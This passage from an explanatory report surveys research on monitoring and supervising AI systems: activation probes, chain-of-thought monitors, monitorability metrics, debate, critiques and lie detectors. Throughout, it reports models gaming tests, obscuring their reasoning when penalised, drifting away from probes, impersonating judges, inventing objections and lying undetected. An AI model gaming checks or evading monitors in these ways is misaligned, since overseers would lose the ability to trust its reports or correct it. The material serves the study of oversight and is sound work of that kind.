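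An activation probe reads the long list of internal numbers, x, that the monitored model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies these by learned weights w, averages the results over all n tokens, and adds a learned constant b:

score = σ((1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b)

The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train a probe, an engineer needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. Running the probe takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. However, a probe's flag comes with no explanation, and the probe may miss kinds of misbehaviour that its training examples didn't include.

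Judges and probes that return scores need a threshold. Engineers usually set it by running the monitor on harmless examples and picking the score that only a tolerable share of them, such as 5%, exceed. That false-positive rate will hold in deployment only if the harmless cases there resemble the examples.

### A weaker model reading a stronger one's reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model while OpenAI was training it. The reasoning model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. One GPT-4o monitor read the model's whole trajectory, including its chain of thought, while another read only its tool calls and final outputs.

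During training, two hacks spread to nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Once the researchers knew about these hacks, they could find them with a simple text search and calculate each monitor's recall.

| Monitor reads | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
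| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are probably too low. The monitors looked for any kind of misbehaviour, so a correct flag for a hack other than the two being scored counted as a false positive.

The 95% recall covers only two simple hacks that the researchers already knew about. The monitor also flagged hacks specific to one task, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were thin or reading the expected answers out of the test files. Baker and colleagues said they had found few coding hacks that it missed, but they did not count them systematically. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and they used its flags to find and close loopholes. Even GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker at programming than GPT-4o, caught some of the hacks.

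### What happened when the verdict entered training

Since the monitor worked so well, a developer might want to penalise whatever it flags. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced agent that could edit the tests, despite instructions not to. They counted a run as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. The GPT-4o monitor read only the chain of thought. When the monitor had no effect on the reward, the agent wrote openly about cheating, and the monitor's recall approached 100% about halfway through training.

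A second agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. It solved more problems honestly than the first agent and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero because the written reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. A developer without the separate check on edited tests would have thought the penalty had worked.

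A monitor that also read the agent's actions would have caught edits this simple. The experiment therefore shows how training can make the chain of thought unreliable evidence, but not how well a complete monitor would work under the same training pressure.

A developer can also keep the monitor out of training and use it only to reject answers. Baker and colleagues simulated this by drawing up to 32 solutions until the monitor accepted one. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the ordinary agent's solutions, which uses a lot of compute but is fairly safe. The penalised agent initially gave more honest solutions than the ordinary agent, and the monitor accepted no more cheats from it. About a quarter of the way through training, the number of cheats accepted from the penalised agent began to rise quickly, while the ordinary agent's stayed low. Stopping training then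 would have produced a better agent, but identifying that point required the independent measure of cheating.

Baker and colleagues therefore recommended leaving the chain of thought free of strong training pressure, even if this makes models somewhat less capable or more expensive. They also worried that closing only the loopholes a monitor flags might gradually favour hacks the monitor can't detect, though they had no evidence of this.

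OpenAI has since adopted much of this advice. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the company uses chain-of-thought monitoring on its frontier reasoning models and internal agents, and aims not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning. OpenAI also plans to report how monitorable each new frontier reasoning model is while such monitoring remains important to its safety strategy.

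Baker and colleagues thought that complex hacks might be hard to carry out without explicit reasoning, which gave some hope that monitors could catch them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) has since weakened that hope by reporting monitoring failures on tasks where the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. A model can evidently depend on written reasoning that leaves out a key influence on its answer.

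### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from a record such as its chain of thought. The record must contain the relevant information, and the monitor must be able to interpret it. The record can be incomplete. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the working.

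OpenAI's main measure is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so an operator can't use it to predict how many flags will be false.

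*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types of test from OpenAI's suite. Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task. Outcome-property tests check whether the reasoning predicts some feature of the final response. Intervention tests add an influence to a problem, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning reveals its effect.

Intervention tests need a correction, because a model will sometimes give the hinted answer without any hint. Let p₁ be how often the model gives that answer with the hint and p₀ how often without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the minimum share of such answers that the hint must have caused, R, to adjust the monitor's recall:

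R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

adjusted recall = min(share of these answers flagged / R, 1)

If a hint raises the rate from 20% to 60%, R is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. A monitor that flags half of the answers then has an adjusted recall of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75. With a false-positive rate of 10%, its g-mean² is about 0.68. The adjustment depends only on the number of flags, so a monitor could get perfect adjusted recall while flagging some answers the hint didn't cause. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, deciding which answers the hint caused requires knowing what would have happened without it.

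Small samples can also create a false decline in monitorability. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and originally kept every problem where the behaviour seemed to increase. If a behaviour occurs 20% of the time with or without the intervention, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so many apparent increases are noise. In one evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. The researchers found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging on these problems, and that the monitor was penalised for not flagging ordinary mistakes as sandbagging.

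The revised method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. It reports no score if fewer than 10% of problems qualify, which was the case from about step 600 of that run. This removes the false decline, but the evaluation can't show whether monitorability changed after that point.

Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* mainly uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as its monitor and has its own rule for excluding weak interventions. A lower score for a new model is informative only if the monitor, tasks and exclusion rules haven't changed.

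### When penalties reduce hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for ways to make training against a monitor safer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments and ran each experiment ten times. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In medical chat, it could earn half credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In biography writing, it could raise its score for detail by making up facts.

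The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors read either its answers or its activations. The researchers trained the activation probe on related data from other tasks. The model judge, Qwen3 235B, received a description of the environment and of reward hacking in general, but not of the loophole. Both monitors used thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 5%.

On the coding tasks, simply penalising flagged answers worked badly. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues compared the real monitors with simulated ones made by flipping true labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because, unlike random errors, they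 follow patterns.

Even random monitor errors matter, because they can make hacking earn more than honest work. Code earned 0.5 points for running and 3 more for passing the tests, and it lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a 90%-accurate monitor, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the expected penalty from false alarms. Honest work therefore earns more here, but hacking would earn more if the model solved fewer than 20% of the problems.

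Including easier problems in training may reduce hacking, possibly because honest solutions earn enough reward to become established before the model finds the loophole. The model initially solved about 20% of the standard training set and 49% of an easier one. Even without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easier set ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the standard set.

#### How the monitors lost accuracy

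Under the judge's penalties, the model added more explanation and justification to its hacks. For instance, the share of hacks with an explanatory passage after the code rose from 5% to 29%. These additions were only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so they account for little of its loss of accuracy.

More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all the judges had performed similarly before training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 as a judge but made GLM worse.

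Adding a second judge may protect less than an engineer would expect. In three runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

Probes lost accuracy in two stages. The model first learned hacks that the probe already tended to miss. After hacking became common, the model's activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues call this second effect representation drift and measure it by running identical answers through the original and trained models.

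A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs of the coding environment suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in new ones. In the new runs, however, its scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale, so a low hacking rate doesn't establish that the probe still works.

#### Stronger and weaker interventions

A penalty has to be large and frequent enough to outweigh the reward for hacking. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps. Models hacked less often in runs with a higher ratio (r = −0.65), but these runs also had more representation drift. The heaviest penalties increased in proportion to the probe's score, and in 40% of the runs that used them, the model's answers became almost entirely incorrect.

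Screening drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. It prevented representation drift but not hacking, because the model could still learn from hacks the probe missed. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

The researchers then combined several changes in the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, added easier problems, and used either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. The table gives the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor.

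| Environment and monitor | Basic penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

The biography probe had 68% recall on its training data but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training. This drop is an example of distribution shift in the monitor, and the extra changes didn't make up for it. Easier problems and screening made this probe's results slightly worse, which is a reason to test each change separately.

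These results come from one small model and loopholes that the researchers could check automatically. The model also had no chain of thought that training could have made less reliable. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Drori and colleagues suggesting that penalties based only on outputs may also obscure a model's reasoning, so keeping the chain of thought out of the reward may not fully protect it.

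### Whether the model evades the probe or changes what it represents

Wong and colleagues interpret representation drift as learned evasion, in which the penalty favours activations that the probe doesn't detect. Alternatively, a model trained on its own hacks may stop representing hacking as deceptive. A deception probe would then have less to detect, even if training had never rewarded the model for evading the probe.

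Informal follow-up experiments with the coding environment partly support the rival explanation. Training without a probe lowered the probe's score on a fixed set of hacks by 0.17, compared with 0.25 when the probe supplied a penalty. On a 20-question quiz about overriding the tests, the original model endorsed doing so on 6 questions, the model trained without a probe on 10, and the model trained with one on 14. Ordinary fine-tuning on the last model's answers, without a monitor, reproduced the full drop in the probe's score.

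Much of the drift therefore doesn't require the probe's reward signal. But the penalty still seems to matter, because it affects which hacks end up in the training data, and both changes were larger with it. The screening result also fits poorly with the rival explanation, since models trained with screening still learned to hack but showed no drift. The hacks that passed the screen may have been ones the model had never represented as deceptive.

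Both explanations give an operator reason to retest a probe after training. If the probe fails because the model has learned to evade it, a new probe trained on the model's current activations might work. If it fails because the model no longer represents hacking as deceptive, other deception probes may fail too, and the change in the model's values is itself a problem.

### Finding when hacking begins

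A developer who knows when hacking started can return to an earlier version of the model. This is difficult when a model judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric, because nobody knows the answers' true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a known bias in the judge:

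training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures crossed set thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. The choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result.

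Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. Hacking began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In those cases, ordinary training made the feature more common before the model had specifically learned to exploit it.

The researchers then gave several detectors the prompts, answers, visible scores and rubrics from the six runs. Two chain-of-thought monitors that examined each step separately missed hacking in three runs. Access to the scores didn't help. In one run, the monitor without scores raised an alarm 146 steps too early.

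An agent that compared answers from different stages of training found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. A habit such as self-praise can look harmless in one answer, and its spread is visible only across many. The agent also used later answers to work out when the habit began, so the result is better evidence for finding when hacking began from logs than for catching it as it happens. Because no run was free of hacking, the comparison doesn't give a false-alarm rate for clean runs.

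Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, tried to predict hacking while it was still rare. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to a hack, measured how often a hack followed, and weighted the result by how likely the model was to write those words itself. Early in training, the estimated rate was as much as 100,000 times too low. The trend in the estimates still correctly separated the hacks that became common from those that didn't, but this mostly meant distinguishing a model trained on hacks from models trained on other data. EleutherAI calls the result inconclusive.

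The underestimates seem to have arisen because hacking began largely by accident, which matters for any chain-of-thought monitor. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful hacks followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. A monitor looking for stated intent would have missed much of the early hacking, when it was easiest to correct.

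### Monitoring activations during generation

A model computes activations for every token, so a probe could in principle raise an alarm before an answer is complete. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested this on Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned versions of each model on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples.

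Their monitor first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any one token. A simple classifier then estimates the probability of hacking at each token. The monitor averages these estimates over the whole reasoning or answer and over four layers of the model, and flags anything that averages at least 0.5.

The researchers trained the monitor only on models fine-tuned on 0% or 100% hacking examples, then tested it on those and on models fine-tuned on mixtures of hacking and non-hacking examples. They compared its results with GPT-4o's labels for the answers. For models fine-tuned on at least some hacking examples, the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was between 0.76 and 0.96.

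In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An alarm that worked early for Llama might therefore come late for Qwen. The reported F1 scores don't measure early warning, because the monitor averages over the complete text before classifying it.

Another weakness is that the training labels identify which model produced the activations, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so the classifier may partly be detecting the effects of fine-tuning rather than hacking. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it detects more than that, but GPT-4o's judgements can also be wrong.

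### Production probes under distribution shift

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that Google DeepMind could run on user requests. These probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks and do not detect reward hacking, but any probe that has to work on unfamiliar inputs faces similar difficulties.

Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of three error rates: false alarms on unrelated requests (weight 50), missed attacks (5) and false alarms on legitimate security questions (2). One extra percentage point of false alarms on unrelated requests therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are.

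The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones, including harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. "Disguised attacks" are requests that another model rewrote to avoid detection.

| Classifier | Short coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
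|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Averaging token scores fails because a short attack has almost no effect on the mean of a long prompt. If ten tokens score 5 and 900,000 others score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but a long prompt contains many harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. Averaging within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest window was a good compromise. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

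Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decided the clear cases, and Flash judged those to which the probe gave intermediate scores. One combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlapped. The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge.

As in any staged review, Flash can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores low. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

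## Experiments on supervising models stronger than their supervisors

Supervisors also have to judge whether an AI system's answers are right, even when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem by giving a weak judge, either a person or a smaller model, questions whose answers the researchers have but the judge doesn't. They then add an aid, such as a critique from a stronger model, and measure how much it improves the judge's verdicts or a model trained on those verdicts.

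### The gap-closed measure

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result with the aid − result without it) / (ceiling − result without it)

The ceiling is the result that full knowledge of the answers would give. If a judge is right 60% of the time alone and 75% with an aid, and the ceiling is 90%, the aid recovers 15 of the 30 missing percentage points, so the PGR is 0.5. An aid that makes the judge less accurate has a negative PGR.

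Performance gap recovered (PGR) depends heavily on the choice of baseline, so it means little without the three results used to calculate it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems. Its accuracy peaked at 72.63% when the reward came from a weaker model's verdicts, 74.74% when that judge also read a critique, and 77.30% when the reward came from the known answers. Adding the critique therefore closed 45% of the gap between the first and third results, although this was a gain of only 2.11 percentage points out of 4.67. If the baseline is instead the judge's own accuracy at solving the problems, 66.70%, training on its unaided verdicts closes 56% of the gap and adding the critique raises this to 76%.

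### Debate with human and model judges

Most debate experiments assign opposing answers to two copies of a strong model and have a weaker judge choose between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Early debates about reading-comprehension questions didn't help human judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models then helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) take this as a sign that some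 of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people who were not experts in the topics, which were little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. The researchers did not hide a passage from the participants. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each of up to 100 words. In the basic experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The table also includes model judges that were not given such a belief.

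| Judge and aid | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate significantly improved people's judgements, but 57.6% accuracy is only slightly better than guessing. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the nine-point difference between their final results could be due to chance. Keeping only the judgements in which people reported at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of all judgements.

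Debate sometimes strengthened a model judge's existing error. When the researchers planted a false belief in Claude Sonnet 4's instructions, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate. Letting several judges discuss the debate had mixed results. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. An operator who wants several model judges should therefore use different models or count independent votes.

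### Model-written critiques

A critique takes less work than a debate because one model examines an answer that another has already given. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) wrote critiques of code. Elasky and colleagues say that such critiques helped people find flaws in model-written code, but that critics also reported problems that didn't exist.

Their own experiment tested when a critique helps a weaker model. A strong model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the judge heard only from the solver. The table gives the change in macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions) and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

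| Strong model and judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

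The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two unsuccessful pairs, it had no meaningful advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the results are explained by the critic's relative skill at judging solutions, the judges' failure to check its opinion, or general ability.

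In the successful pairs, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is especially useful in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rebuttals. A developer can therefore start with a single critique, after checking on labelled examples that the critic outperforms the judge.

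Each critic came from the same model family as its judge, so the two may share blind spots. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*. The authors thought it was probably right and planned to test critics from other families.

Some weak judges may do better if the stronger models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2025–26) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by an average of 6.3%, but lowered two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used one pair of models.

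### Training against a judge with a critic

A critic might also help a judge stay accurate under the pressure of training, which made other monitors less accurate. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, simulated this pressure with best-of-n sampling, for n up to 20. Choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but not when it had a critic. The experiment used only ten coding questions.

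Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both the solver and the critic. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of those judgments in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in the run that set the performance ceiling.

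Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward rose. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who has no known answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

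The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

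In preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. So a critic that improves labels on a fixed set of answers, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, may not be enough during training. Training both roles is slower, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

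### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model to learn the intended task without copying all its supervisor's mistakes, and gives the supervisor no help. Burns and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2023, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. They also train another copy of the larger model on correct labels and use its performance as the ceiling. Burns and colleagues also added a training term that reinforces the larger model's own confident predictions.

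Later results suggest that this works least well when supervisors need it most. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the teacher and student were closer in size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of corruption that might arise in use, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of them. In the theoretical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), stopping early while training on weak labels does not make the student converge on the right answers, because the labels are biased.

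Much better results are possible on a fixed benchmark. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of its researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. But PGR had become a proxy reward because the agents were using it as their target, and Anthropic says they hacked it in ways the company hadn't anticipated. Anthropic now considers designing good evaluations the main bottleneck in this research.

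### Using lie detectors to guide labelling

Another approach reserves the expensive supervisor for suspicious answers. Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), developed at the research organisation FAR.AI, first trains an activation probe on a small set of truthful and deceptive answers. The probe then scores the answers that will train a reward model for deception. Answers that score above a threshold go to a trusted, expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one that a plausible lie can fool.

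The experiments simulate both labellers. A truthful answer has a value of 1, a lie that the probe misses has a value of 2, and a flagged lie has a value of −1. The chance that the labels favour the lie is

P(lie preferred) = exp(value of lie) / (exp(value of lie) + exp(value of truth))

The labels prefer a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the probe misses the lie and 12% of the time when the probe flags it. On average, they therefore favour the truth once the probe's recall exceeds about 38%. However, the reward model can learn to distinguish missed lies from flagged ones, and training then rewards the kind of lies the probe misses. The method therefore needs recall much higher than 38%.

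Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that reinforcement learning under some settings produced models that evaded the lie detector and lied in more than 85% of answers. It produced honest models if the detector's recall (the share of lies it caught) was high enough or a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Training directly on the labelled pairs, which gives the model less opportunity to discover new kinds of lie, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

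*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests from models of up to 8 billion parameters to one of 405 billion. With recall set at 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. They fell reliably with size only when recall was at least 80%. Larger reward models sometimes learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies better, but larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which helped offset this. Retraining the probe on the finished models' activations gave similar results, so the representation drift seen in other experiments doesn't seem to explain the low rates.

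The method saves money only if it produces few false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in a summary for FAR.AI that, at 90% recall, a probe trained on the same kind of data as the model flagged 3 of every 1,000 honest Llama answers. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged 37 and 140. For Qwen models, the rate rose from 19 per 1,000 to between 430 and 670, so trusted labellers would have to review about half of the honest answers. Probes trained on text from other models also worked poorly on a model's own answers.

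A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged answer without review. It led to similar rates of undetected deception, about 10% to 20% when recall was at least 90%. According to the FAR.AI summary, this depends on a low false-positive rate, although performance did not fall in one of the paper's tests where the rate reached roughly 50%. Since the method gives flagged honest answers a negative reward, a developer should also check whether it makes the model less helpful or candid, which the deception rate doesn't measure.

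The 14% figure isn't an estimate of how often a commercial model lies, because each test prompt contains sensitive information that the model could conceal, and every labelled pair contains one truthful answer and one lie. Someone who can read the prompt could spot these lies without a probe. The experiments did not include reasoning models or lies about facts missing from the conversation.

### People checking AI work

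Human supervisors can become less careful when they see an AI system's judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which an AI assistant had low confidence. When the assistant was right, showing people only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the assistant was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, which was not a significant difference. Other forms of help caused over-reliance, and some reduced accuracy so much when the assistant was wrong that they brought no overall gain.

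*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where the AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's suggested answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions it had answered correctly. The gain on the 76 it had answered incorrectly was 5.3 points and not significant. When a suggestion was incorrect, people who saw it adopted it more than half the time.

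*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check whether a case meets the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. People working alone were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. With its help, they matched or exceeded its accuracy on most requirements. They caught most of its mistakes but still relied on it too much in some cases.

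Supervisors can also mistake correct work for flawed work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. They were more likely to judge the flawed work correctly than the error-free work. Prompting them to examine the plan's assumptions gave the highest accuracy. A test that contains only flawed work would miss these false alarms, which waste time and may lead reviewers to make a correct answer wrong.

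### Whether these tests resemble real supervision

Measuring accuracy in these experiments requires known answers, but real supervisors need help most when nobody knows the answer. Choosing between one true and one false statement is also unusually simple. A debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment has at most about 600 words, which a person can read in a few minutes, while a coding agent may change thousands of lines of code. Hiding passages from the supervisor also gives the AI system an artificial advantage, since a real supervisor can often read the same documents as the system but understands them less well.

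Newer experiments answer part of this objection by showing the whole problem to a judge less capable than the solver. Kenton and colleagues add that a developer may well use its previous model to judge the next one, as their experiment did. But they acknowledge that their judge and solver have similar designs and training data, so people supervising a far more capable system may face different failures. Mathematics also has clear right answers, whereas a persuasive argument about research plans or values may be much harder to tell from a sound one. Elasky and colleagues likewise treat the use of critics on open-ended work as a hypothesis.

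Tests that score answers to separate questions also miss much of what a deployed system does. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, argues that supervisors need to keep measuring how close the whole system is to failure and which situations bring it closer. An aid that succeeds in a known-answer test is therefore worth trying on real work, with experts carefully checking a random sample of its verdicts.

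### Laboratory results and production use

Developers already use human and model ratings to train commercial systems, but the evidence here for debate training, critics that help weaker judges, and SOLiD comes from laboratory experiments. Such gains may not carry over to production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment closed 97% of the gap in the laboratory but vanished in production.

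## Testing before release with adversarial prompts and replayed traffic

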